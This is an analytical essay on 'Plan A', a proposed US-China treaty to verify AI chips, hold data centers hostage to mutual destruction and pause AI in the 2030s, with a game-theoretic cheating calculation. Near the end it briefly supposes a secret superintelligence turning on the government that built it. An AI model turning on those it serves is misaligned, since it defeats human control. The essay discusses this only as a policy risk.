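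Plan A assumes that neither country trusts the other. Both would control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centers that the other side could audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the project, the planners think they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Each government would regulate its own companies, which would have to publish their AI research. The two countries would then raise a shared limit on AI ability, and pause in the mid-2030s when AI could match top human experts.

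If China has computing power equal to two million H100s, hiding 1.5% of it could keep about 30,000 outside the system, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, which is 100 times MIRI's limit. The planners accept this risk because they calculate that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, while the legal projects kept improving. Their tracing estimate may be optimistic, because smuggled chips seldom have accurate sales records. Inspectors with access to Chinese sites would find some of these chips but would not know how many they had missed.

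Plan A punishes cheating by making each country's data centers vulnerable to the other. The United States would build nearly all of its new data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and the chips would stop working unless China kept sending them electronic permission to run. China would build in Canada on the same terms. If either country broke the agreement, the other could destroy the cheater's computers, and the cheater could do the same in return.

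The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how the countries would destroy each other's computers but not how they would settle disputes. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a Chinese training method, and the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until they agree. A treaty normally gives its members a procedure for such disputes. Kokotajlo replied that his team might work on a procedure later, and that the plan would be better than the present race even without one. Both governments would still have to accept the threat to their computers before they knew the rules for settling disputes.

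A country whose economy depended less on AI chips could also use the threat to gain an advantage by having both sides' computers destroyed, according to the discussion below the essay. A violation would also be less obvious than a missile launch, which radar can detect. A panel of experts might have to decide whether a new kind of training was dangerous, and they could disagree.

The plan assumes that China will join because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. But the same essay notes that China leads in areas including batteries, electricity production and industrial robots. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and leaves open whether that lead will grow or shrink. Raschka's December comparison of public models found a gap of only about three months. China may therefore not believe it needs a deal to avoid losing. Kokotajlo conceded that this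 would weaken China's motive, but argued that a closer race would give the United States more reason to want a deal.

American politics is another obstacle. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide property disputes. A president could not simply order Google to move its computers to Mongolia. Even if Congress agreed, Beijing would have to consider what the next Congress might do. *Introducing Plan A* treats the agreement's eventual collapse as a serious risk, noting that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. It argues that this is a reason to make progress quickly while the agreement holds, which is also a reason to oppose MIRI's halt of several decades.

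### When cheating pays

A simple calculation shows what an agreement has to achieve. Let *G* be what a country gains by cheating without being caught, *C* what it loses if inspectors catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. Both amounts are measured against keeping the agreement. Cheating pays if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *C*

which is the same as

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *C*)

Suppose a secret training run would bring a country an advantage worth 10 if undetected, and a loss of 30 from sanctions and lost trust if caught. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 10/40, or 25%. The table gives this break-even point for other invented values.

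| Situation | Gain if undetected | Cost if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful advantage, heavy penalty | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Useful advantage, light penalty | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Useful advantage, heavy penalty, and fear that the rival is cheating | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Advantage that decides everything | 1,000 | 30 | 97% |

Suppose Washington fears a 30% chance that China will cheat and win, and counts that outcome as a loss of 100. A secret American program that prevented the loss would be worth another 30 on average, so the gain from cheating would rise from 10 to 40. Washington might then break an agreement that it would have preferred to keep. Good inspections therefore make cheating riskier and also give each side less reason to fear that the other is already cheating.

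The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would win at less than 10% in its scenario and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. That conclusion does not follow from the percentage alone. With a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of being penalized, cheating is still worthwhile if the benefit of victory is more than nine times the harm of the penalty. A government that expected victory to bring lasting control of the world might well value it that highly.

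A reader of the project's blog raised another objection, that China would benefit from signing and cheating regardless of the outcome, because the agreement would slow the United States. This is a better reason to sign than to cheat, since China would get the same benefit by complying. But the slowdown could reduce the penalty for cheating, because the end of the agreement would hurt China less if it had used the time to catch up.

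The calculation also depends on how dangerous leaders think AI itself is. If they thought a secret superintelligence was as likely to turn on them as to obey them, and feared that disaster as much as they wanted victory, the expected gain of 1,000 would fall to zero. Supporters of both proposals rely heavily on governments coming to believe something like this. One participant in the online debate about Plan A doubted that this belief would be enough, arguing that such governments would agree on a lower limit but each would then be tempted to go a little above it.

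### A short lead that decides everything

Nuclear agreements could tolerate some cheating because a country gained little from a small violation. New START, which expired in 2026, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. If Russia had hidden 50 more, it still could not have destroyed every American submarine, and the United States would have had years to respond. A secret AI project would be far more tempting if it could turn a lead of a few weeks into permanent superiority, since a country that had already won might also escape the penalty. Inspectors would have to catch almost every attempt in time to stop it. If they detected 99% of violations but a tenth of those too late, they would stop only 89%, below the 97% needed in the example.

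Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A could make this danger worse, because it restrains AI software from about 2030 but lets the number of chips grow. The world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The planners estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Forethought uses that estimate to calculate that an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, when an inspection that took three days to confirm a violation would be too slow.

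The threat to destroy the cheater's data centers might also fail. If the United States cheated, China could carry out the threat, but it would then lose its own data centers, and the Americans might already have copied their new model to a safe place. Forethought adds that each country would keep some older chips in storage, and that the United States has a much larger share of these. Mutual destruction would therefore cut China's computing power from about half of the American total to about a tenth. Chinese leaders might decide to join the race instead, and American leaders could foresee this before cheating.

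Forethought still sympathizes with Plan A's basic aim but suggests reversing its method at first, by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. A cheater would then have less computing power to race ahead with. But new software can leak to secret projects, and it might produce AI whose reasoning is harder for people to follow. Kokotajlo's team also recognized the danger of stockpiled chips, so their plan calls for destroying the new data centers if the agreement collapses.

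A more drastic suggestion, from the debate about Plan A, is to destroy many existing chips and the factories that make them. Its proposer thinks a country that broke the agreement would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train a leading model, which would give others time to notice and respond. Kokotajlo answered that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter much more if countries had given up the rest.
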